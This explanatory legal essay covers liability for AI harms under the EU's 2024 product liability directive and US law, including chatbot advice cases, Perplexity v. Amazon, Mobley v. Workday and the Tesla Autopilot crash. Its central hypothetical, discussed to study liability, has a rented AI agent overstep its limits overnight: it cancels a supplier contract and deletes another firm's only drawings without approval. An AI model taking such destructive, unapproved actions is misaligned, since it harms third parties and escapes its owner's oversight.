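The plaintiffs in San Francisco still have to persuade a judge that ChatGPT is a product. European legislators settled that question for software in 2024, when they replaced a product liability law from 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, however careful they were. Member states must pass national laws to put the directive into effect by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market or enter service after that date, according to the European Parliament's summary of the final act, *Liability for defective products*.

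Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the new ones may not at first cover a chatbot that is already available. That will probably change before long, because a substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the change. Unless product safety law sets another test, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and also alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Correcting a few wrong answers wouldn't qualify, but giving a homework chatbot a new model that interprets medical scans probably would.

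### Who counts as the manufacturer

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre, and its preamble expressly names AI systems. A free chatbot also counts if a business supplies it. Files with instructions for making an object on a machine such as a 3D printer are products too. If a shop sells an AI-generated file for a 3D-printed toy and the toy breaks into sharp pieces, the file itself may be a defective product.

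The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has someone else design or make it, or presents it as its own by putting a name or trademark on it. An operator that rents a model and sells the result under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about companies selling AI agents. If the model is a defective component, its developer is also liable, and the victim can claim the whole sum from either company. But the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the operator's design or instructions. The developer would have a good argument, for example, if the operator had set up a health chatbot never to send anyone to a doctor.

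Merely using AI at work does not make someone a manufacturer, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. He gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. In his view, she is still liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules.

### When the manufacturer is out of reach

A victim is unlikely to collect compensation from a foreign manufacturer that has disappeared. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the authorised representative, someone in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to act for it. If the EU has neither, the fulfilment service is liable, meaning a business that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the goods without owning them. If there is no fulfilment service in the EU either, the victim can ask a shop or other distributor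 to name a liable business in the EU or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month.

The rules treat an online platform like a distributor only if it presents the goods in a way that would lead an average consumer to think they came from the platform or from a trader under its control. A platform that only connects buyers and sellers keeps the notice-based protection of the Digital Services Act.

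Morgan McMillan, who lost in Texas, would probably have won this part of her case in Europe. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote control for a seller in China, so it would have been liable as the fulfilment service if there was no importer or representative in the EU. Kisha Loomis would have had a harder case because Amazon never handled her hoverboard. She would have had to show that the listing looked like Amazon's own offer, and Amazon could still have avoided liability by promptly naming a liable business in the EU.

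The list works less well for chatbots, because nobody stores or packs them. If a small developer outside the EU offers one to Europeans through a website, the victim needs an importer or an authorised representative to claim against, and it is unclear who, if anyone, counts as the importer.

### Software that changes after release

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but the court considers what the public is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer expects. It must also consider foreseeable use, including predictable carelessness by adults and predictable behaviour by children. A product is not defective just because a better one exists.

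According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The preamble isn't binding, but courts use it to interpret the directive. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would therefore help a developer much less than OpenAI's warnings helped the company in Georgia.

The court also has to consider a product's ability to learn or gain new features after release. Under the preamble to the final text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raised the possibility that, on one reading of the rules, a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning would be beyond the manufacturer's control, but the preamble strongly suggests otherwise. Aesthetify's argument that its chatbot worked autonomously would fail under that wording.

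Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. They keep control for as long as they can supply updates, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers almost always keeps control of it.

The new rules keep the development-risk defence. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew. The preamble applies this test to the whole period in which the company controls the product. If a developer releases a chatbot in January and researchers report a new type of dangerous failure in June, the defence would look weak by July, even if it had been sound at launch.

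Developers might argue, as California's AB 316 still allows, that the defect was a single unforeseeable sentence. Member states can keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, or remove it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

### A company with no test records

A victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can limit who sees trade secrets. The company may have to compile a new document from data it already holds, such as a readable table of test results instead of raw logs. The company can also ask for evidence from the victim, which might include their other conversations with the chatbot.

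The victim normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or the product obviously malfunctioned. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

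The European Parliament and Council added a further presumption partly with machine learning in mind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. This is a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

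If the company never tested its chatbot's medical answers, or kept no records of the tests, that does not automatically create a presumption, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". But the victim's expert could put the same question to the chatbot 50 times and show the judge 20 dangerous answers. That would probably be enough to show that a defect was likely, and the company would have no test results to offer in response. If the company had since replaced the model, the expert could no longer run the test, but the victim would have a stronger argument that proof was excessively difficult.

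The company's position is even worse if a law required the product to log its own operation and the product could not do so. The preamble treats that as a breach of a safety requirement, which means the product is presumed defective.

Germany's chambers of industry and commerce object, in DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and will force companies to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. That documentation is a real cost, particularly for small firms. But when nobody reviews a program's output, records of how the company tested the program may be the only evidence that it took care.

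### Damage the directive does not cover

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Victims can also claim for resulting financial losses, such as lost wages after an injury, and for pain and suffering where national law allows. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage. Neither a contract nor national law can cap what the victim recovers.

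Financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive. Harm to reputation is not covered either, because it is not on the directive's exhaustive list of damage. National laws on these harms still apply.

Free and open-source software is also outside the rules if its makers develop or supply it without commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. The supply is commercial if the makers charge for the software or take users' personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility.

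The exclusion of information is harder to apply. According to the preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of files such as e-books. A presentation on the German government's bill by the medical technology association BVMed (2026) draws the same distinction, listing AI systems as products but not the mere content of digital files. A chatbot is hard to classify this way because it is an AI system whose purpose is to produce content.

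### Bad medical advice and a libelled shopkeeper

A man might tell a chatbot that he has kidney disease and ask which painkiller he can safely take every day for his back. It recommends ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys, and two months later he needs dialysis. He has suffered a personal injury, and the developer is the manufacturer. The public may reasonably expect a chatbot not to recommend that drug to him. A line telling him to consult a doctor would not cure the defect, although a court could reduce his compensation if he had been negligent. The company might argue that his kidneys were failing anyway, but the presumptions about causation would help him rebut this.

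The defendant's best argument would be that the claim is about information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The court was applying the 1985 directive, but the new directive's preamble says that information is not a product, which suggests that the result would be the same today.

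The man could reply that a newspaper column is fixed content, while the chatbot composed its answer by running software, and that according to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". This seems the better view, because otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude most of what a chatbot does. He would be wise to challenge how the chatbot handles questions from people with known illnesses, not just one sentence, much as Megan Garcia's lawyers challenged the design of Character.AI in Florida. A national court will probably have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

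The same chatbot might also tell people that a jeweller in Lyon sells stolen watches, driving her customers away for a month. She may be able to prove the defect more easily than the man with kidney disease, because the accusation is false, but she gets nothing under the directive because she has lost only income and reputation. If the episode caused a medically recognised depression, she could claim for the illness but not for the lost income.

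She would have to use national law, as the Munich publisher did against Google. The directive would not have helped most of the victims in the earlier cases about chatbots and search summaries either. Jake Moffatt lost only money, and the publisher and Wolf River Electric are companies.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Germany's parliament passed the law implementing the EU rules on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria is further behind. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and on 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill.

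A country's delay affects victims because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian injured by a new chatbot in January might have to sue under the existing 1988 act, and perhaps claim against the state for its delay. It is disputed whether software is a product under that act. Januschewsky advises software companies not to count on the gap lasting. He thinks that for small firms that build their own software, the new rules matter more than the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation.

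Larger companies have complained too. In a Lobbyregister des Bundestages (2026) entry, the Federation of German Industries warns that the changes tilt a balanced system against industry and invite abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to read the new provisions narrowly.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have included claims for harm outside the product rules. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, the proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if the provider refused. Courts would also have presumed that the company's fault had caused the AI's output, but only if the claimant first showed that the company had broken a relevant law and that its negligence had probably influenced the output.

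The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, 2026). The official reason was "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states (quoted in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). The withdrawal also suited the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make European business more competitive.

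Some politicians want the withdrawn AI liability rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said nobody calls innovative, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. The product directive leaves a gap at those stages because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

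### AI Act records as evidence

The AI Act requires companies to keep records that could help a victim, but it does not compensate anyone, so it is only a partial answer to van Sparrentak. *LAAF* (2026) identifies four central duties for high-risk systems: human oversight, technical documentation and logging, monitoring and incident reports after release, and adequate accuracy and security. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that the Act gives only the authorities access to the documentation. Under the product directive, an injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to hand over the same documentation. If it shows that the company broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury, the court presumes that the product was defective.

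Much of that file is not required yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, but it produces little evidence about safety. A general chatbot that happens to answer a medical question is probably not a high-risk system anyway.

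Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Developers whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice also asks these developers to record who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department. With those records, a victim's lawyer would know whom to ask about a missing test.

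Companies that follow the code will probably expect this to reduce their liability, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) predicts. The product directive does not provide for such a reduction. It exempts a company only if obeying the law made the product defective, and following the code does not qualify because the code is voluntary. Good test results could still persuade a court that the chatbot was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

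The names might be most useful to the jeweller, because her claim for damages under national law may depend on whether someone at the company was careless. But the product directive's disclosure rules do not apply to her claim, and the AI Liability Directive would have required disclosure only for high-risk systems. She has to rely on whatever access to evidence French procedure gives her.

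## Who answers for an AI agent that acts without approval?

Someone who asks a chatbot about painkillers can read the answer before taking any. An AI agent takes actions itself, such as sending messages, buying things, and changing or deleting files, and it may have finished before anyone looks.

Suppose the owner of a small furniture company rents an agent and tells it to cut monthly costs by 10%. She gives it access to the company's email and cloud storage and goes home. Overnight it emails the cardboard supplier to cancel a contract with eleven months left. It also empties a large shared folder so that the company can move to a cheaper storage plan. The folder held the only copy of drawings that belong to a design studio.

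The supplier has lost eleven months of orders and the studio has lost its drawings, though neither agreed to the developer's terms of use. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help either business even if this had happened in Europe, because companies can't claim under them.

### Contracts that no person read

The supplier has the simpler claim, because American law covered automated contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Connecticut's version, which Ayres and Balkin quote in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

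The act's official commentary describes an electronic agent as a person's tool, so despite the name, it is not an agent in the sense that a lawyer or an estate agent is. The commentary counts the tool's actions as that person's own, so the furniture company can't disown the cancellation email by saying that nobody there wrote or read it.

Whether the company owes anything depends on the contract. If either side could leave on 30 days' notice, the email probably just gave notice. If the company had committed to the full year, the email was a refusal to perform, and the supplier can claim its lost profit. American sales law generally lets a buyer take back such a refusal until the seller has relied on it or treated the contract as over. A prompt phone call might therefore save the contract, unless the supplier had already sold its production slot to someone else.

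A federal law from 2000 adds that a contract made through an electronic agent is valid so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That condition is easy to meet when a program reorders paper whenever stock falls below ten boxes, but harder when an agent told to save money signs a five-year warehouse lease. With human agents, courts ask whether the principal (the person the agent acts for) gave the other side reason to believe that the agent had authority. An email from the company's own address would usually give that impression, at least for an ordinary purchase. The dissenting judge in *Quoine*, the Singapore case about trading programs, wanted a similar approach.

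The state rules also protect people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's program. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 can often cancel if the website gave her no chance to correct the number and she reports the mistake promptly. But this protection covers errors by an individual, so it doesn't obviously help a shopper whose own AI agent ordered 100 by mistake.

### An agent on Amazon's website

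None of this helps the studio if it had no contract with the furniture company covering the files. The studio could argue that the agent is a tool, so the owner emptied the folder herself. The most important American ruling on AI agents so far took that view of an agent, although the dispute was about shopping.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes how the agent works on Amazon. It takes screenshots of what the user's browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the store, and Perplexity declined to make the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

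Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and that much of the case depended on the proper analogy (Stockopedia).

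On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was the one who accessed Amazon, through her own browser. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users into criminals for trying a new kind of browser.

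The ruling is narrow. The court said it did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The result also depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's directly. If the furniture company's agent runs on the developer's servers and logs in to the storage account from there, the developer can't rely on that part of the reasoning.

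*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to revisit its decision against Amazon. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, adds that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new agent, the evening before. People who tried to use Muse to shop on Amazon got a message that an unauthorised agent breaks the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed".

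That wording implies that the customer is responsible. If the agent is only a tool, the person using it has broken Amazon's terms, and the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still enforce those terms against its users. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, worries that people could face serious legal risk unless they check that they have permission to visit every site. He also thinks Amazon made its wishes clear and can fairly ask why the law shouldn't back them.

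Treating the agent as a tool makes its owner the person who emptied the folder, but that isn't enough for the studio to win either. Claims for deliberately interfering with someone's property generally require that she meant to affect those files, and she didn't know the agent would touch them. The studio would have to show that she was careless.

No court seems to have ruled yet on a case in which an AI agent destroyed a stranger's files or cancelled a contract on its own initiative, so the studio's lawyers would have to build their case from decisions like this one.

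### Treating the agent like an employee

If a human assistant had carelessly emptied the folder, the studio could have sued the furniture company without proving that the owner did anything wrong. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and trained them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders want much the same rule for software. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way. A company pays when its human writers, lawyers or doctors make mistakes. If it could avoid paying by using AI, it would have a reason to replace those people even when the AI made more mistakes. The essay cites *Moffatt*, the Air Canada chatbot case, as one example.

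A program can't legally be an agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent agrees to act. A court could still apply the rule by analogy, without treating software as a person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes roughly this approach, separating an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct to someone else. The law firm Jones Walker quotes its argument that attribution "can operate without status".

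An employer isn't usually liable when an employee acts purely for their own purposes, and anyone applying the employer rule to AI agents has to decide whether to keep that exception. If a courier hits a cyclist on the way to a delivery, the employer pays, but probably not if the courier was driving the van to a bank robbery. Emptying the folder served the goal the owner had set, so it would fall within the agent's "work". An agent that used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency for nobody in particular would be harder to classify. The exception exists because employees have lives of their own, so there seems little reason to apply it to a company whose worker is software.

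A more serious objection is that Schneier and Sanders's rule depends on who "deploys" an agent. They discuss a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. But the customer told the agent to go shopping, so she could reasonably be considered the deployer. The rule works well against an airline with a chatbot on its website, but less well when the deployer is an individual with a laptop and only the developer could have found the fault.

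### Workday and the rejected applicant

A company can be another company's agent, and a job applicant in California has sued Workday on that basis. Workday sells software that screens applicants for employers. The applicant, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file.

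In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that the main federal law against job discrimination counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Workday could therefore be directly liable if employers had handed it part of their hiring.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever anyone intended, so they are well suited to cases about software. As she read the complaint, the program did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote and was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

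The alleged agent in *Mobley* is Workday, not its algorithm, so the requirement that an agent be a person was not an obstacle. The harder requirement was that a principal have the right to control its agent, because an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. Chang's essay answers that the right to control is enough, even if the principal seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract.

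This is a reasonable reading of the Restatement, but it would make many suppliers agents, since almost any customer can end a contract. Chang limits it by considering how much the vendor's output influences the decision, so a company that scores applicants would be an agent, but one that only supplies a searchable database of them would not.

The case has grown very large, but the court has not decided whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 Lin allowed a nationwide group of applicants to join the age claim, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. Workday argues that the age discrimination law doesn't let applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Lin largely denied Workday's latest motion to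 dismiss. Duane Morris lawyers describe that ruling as mostly procedural.

The furniture company's AI agent resembles Workday's software more than a database, because it chose which contract to cancel and which folder to empty. The studio would therefore cite *Mobley* to argue that the developer was the furniture company's agent. If a court agreed, the studio could sue the developer for its own wrongdoing, since agents are personally liable for torts they commit while working for others. But *Mobley* relies on the words "any agent" in a discrimination statute, and the law on deleted files contains nothing similar. The developer would cite *Perplexity*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that the user was the one acting even though the company's servers told the browser what to do next.

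### Judging conduct without intentions

Ayres and Balkin start from the fact that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. A program has no intentions in the human sense, so a business that uses one might escape those rules. They propose judging AI by objective standards, under which a court compares what happened with what a reasonable person would have done. Where a rule requires intent, the law would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies behind the program would be liable.

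They defend this by examining why a defendant's state of mind matters in law. In defamation, the actual malice rule exists because people who fear lawsuits will stop saying valuable things. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. They also think nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

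Under this approach, a court would ask whether a reasonable assistant told to cut costs would have emptied a folder containing another firm's drawings without asking first. A reasonable assistant surely would not have, so the furniture company would owe the studio what it would have owed if a human assistant had made the same mistake.

Ayres and Balkin would also let the studio sue over the owner's own carelessness in supervising the agent, a claim that existing negligence law already covers. In a 1947 case about another barge, Judge Learned Hand, who had decided *The T.J. Hooper*, wrote that a precaution is required when its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm, or $B < P \times L$. If, to use invented figures, an agent with free access to shared storage wrongly deletes something valuable once in 500 nights, and redrawing the lost designs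 costs $25,000, the expected loss is $50 a night. Having the agent list the files it wants to delete and wait for approval might take the owner two minutes, so she was probably careless to skip it.

If the agent asks her to approve every step, she will click "yes" without reading after the fortieth request, and her approval will offer little protection. A sensible precaution would require approval only for steps that are hard to reverse or that affect someone else's property. The owner could also have kept a backup or denied the agent access to the shared folder.

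The developer could also have made the agent move files to a bin for 30 days, or refuse to delete anything an outside user had created. Ayres and Balkin would treat the lack of such safeguards much like a defective design. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues go further in *Law-Following AI* (2025) and propose designing agents to obey the law. An agent built that way might not have deleted the studio's drawings, but it might still have cancelled the cardboard contract, since breaking a contract usually costs money without being illegal.

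Even with a good design claim, the studio might recover nothing from the developer, because it is unclear whether a deleted drawing counts as property. If it doesn't, the loss is purely financial, and courts are usually reluctant to compensate such losses.

Objective standards also require choosing what to compare the program with, and Ayres and Balkin's choice depends on the area of law. They compare it with a human agent for contracts and professional services, but with a defectively designed product for defamation, where they reject the comparison with a journalist. These comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose an agent makes half as many harmful mistakes as human assistants do, but some are mistakes no human would make. Someone judging one of those mistakes by itself would call it unreasonable, while someone judging the whole design might call it an improvement on human assistants.

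Ayres and Balkin's argument about speech also has a weak point. A developer would reply that readers have an interest in what a chatbot writes, even if the chatbot has no rights. They answer that the public's interest in hearing a human speaker doesn't protect someone who defames with actual malice. That is true, but it doesn't show that readers would be no worse off if liability didn't require actual malice. The Supreme Court also derived the actual malice rule from the Constitution, so a legislature couldn't simply replace it.

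Gervais and Nay question whether AI conduct always lacks intention. They draw on experiments in which agents persist with a goal and develop strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This would matter to the studio mainly if it sought punitive damages or relied on a tort that requires intent.

### Strict liability for the developer

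The negligence theories fail if everyone was careful. The studio would still have lost its drawings even if the owner had required approval for deletions and kept a backup that happened to be corrupt, and the developer had tested the agent thoroughly.

American courts impose strict liability for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, that are not in common use and carry a serious risk of physical harm even when people are careful. An AI agent doing office work hardly fits this description, because deleting drawings causes no physical harm and AI is very widely used. Strict liability for agents outside product law would therefore probably need a statute.

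The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The focus on third parties makes sense, because strangers can't negotiate with a developer or refuse to use its product.

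Much would depend on the meaning of "unintended". Nobody intended to destroy the studio's drawings, but the owner intended the agent to find savings, and emptying a big folder is a fairly direct way to save on storage. A developer would say that the agent followed a bad instruction, while the studio would say that no competent agent should read "cut costs" as permission to delete another firm's work. If a user's vague instruction is enough to make every result "intended", the clause would cover very little.

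Other proposals would divide liability differently. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. They argued that this would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability is a much bigger step than damages, and it would be hard to justify for an owner whose only fault was a vague instruction. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

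The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and developers could not use waivers or force victims into arbitration. The bill would add to existing claims without replacing them.

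One objection to any strict liability for developers is that they don't know what customers will connect their agents to. The same agent might tidy a student's photos or have access to a hospital's records, and its developer can't inspect either setup. The reply is that the developer decides what permissions the agent can accept and what the agent does before deleting something. This reply seems stronger when applied to a developer that sells a finished agent than to one that only supplies the underlying model for someone else's product.

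Strict product liability also tends to exclude harm done before a product's release, as the EU directive does. Jahangir reports that recent incidents with agents, some during testing, have intensified Europe's debate over who is responsible. A rule about models' actions against third parties could protect a stranger whose computers an agent damages during a test, if the rule applies from the start of testing.

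### A firm with nobody in it

So far the furniture company has had an owner. Claims Journal reported that in July 2026 Delaware officials announced a plan for a new legal form, the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so other states would probably notice.

An AIC would solve one of the problems with agency law, because the firm would be a legal person that could make contracts and appear in court. The cardboard supplier would know whom to sue, which it wouldn't if the agent ran on a rented server for an owner nobody could find.

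The firm might be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court awards. If an AIC with $3,000 in its account destroys $25,000 worth of a studio's drawings, the studio can win its case but collect at most $3,000. The AIC's founders could move its profits elsewhere and start another AIC.

Ordinary companies can be judgment-proof too, since limited liability generally protects shareholders from the company's debts. But limited liability doesn't protect a person who commits the tort. An employee who carelessly destroys someone's files can be liable alongside the company, and so can a director who ordered it. A firm that runs itself may have no such person. The studio could still try to sue whoever set the firm up, or the developer of its software, but it would again have to prove carelessness or a defect.

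Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. For two thousand years the law has recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, can act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for them.

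Delaware could meet part of her objection by requiring each AIC to name a person with the power to shut it down and the duty to answer for it in court. That person might not have $25,000 either, so the studio could still go unpaid unless the firm also had to hold a minimum amount of money or carry insurance.

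## How is the loss shared among developer, operator, user and insurer?

The studio whose drawings an AI agent deleted can blame both the furniture company, whose owner gave the agent access to a shared folder, and the developer, which let the agent delete another firm's files without asking. Both will answer that the studio should have kept copies. Suppose a jury puts the loss at $25,000 and finds the furniture company 60% responsible, the developer 30% and the studio 10%.

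Under comparative fault, a victim's own share of the blame reduces the award, so the studio is entitled to $22,500. (In many states, a victim who bears more than half the blame gets nothing.) If liability is several, each defendant owes only its own share, which is $15,000 for the furniture company and $7,500 for the developer. If liability is joint and several, the studio can collect the whole $22,500 from either of them. Contribution lets a defendant that paid more than its share recover the excess, so a developer that paid everything could claim $15,000 from the furniture company. Indemnity shifts a loss from one party to another. If the developer had promised to indemnify the furniture company, the developer would bear the full $22,500.

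The choice of rule matters most when a liable party can't pay. If the furniture company goes bankrupt, the studio collects $7,500 under several liability, but $22,500 from the developer under joint and several liability. The developer can then seek contribution from the furniture company, but that claim is worth little. States differ, and many mix the two rules. Florida largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006, which affected the best-known American verdict about a person supervising an automated system.

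### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was commuting in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but required him to keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

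McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He settled separately with the victims' side, who also sued Tesla. The case against Tesla was stronger than it first sounds. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake.

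Tesla's own data also showed that McGee supervised the car poorly. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

The plaintiffs' experts said Tesla could have disabled the steering feature for a week after three forced shutdowns, explained to the driver why it had shut off, or blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. The plaintiffs said Cadillac already blocked its own system on such roads.

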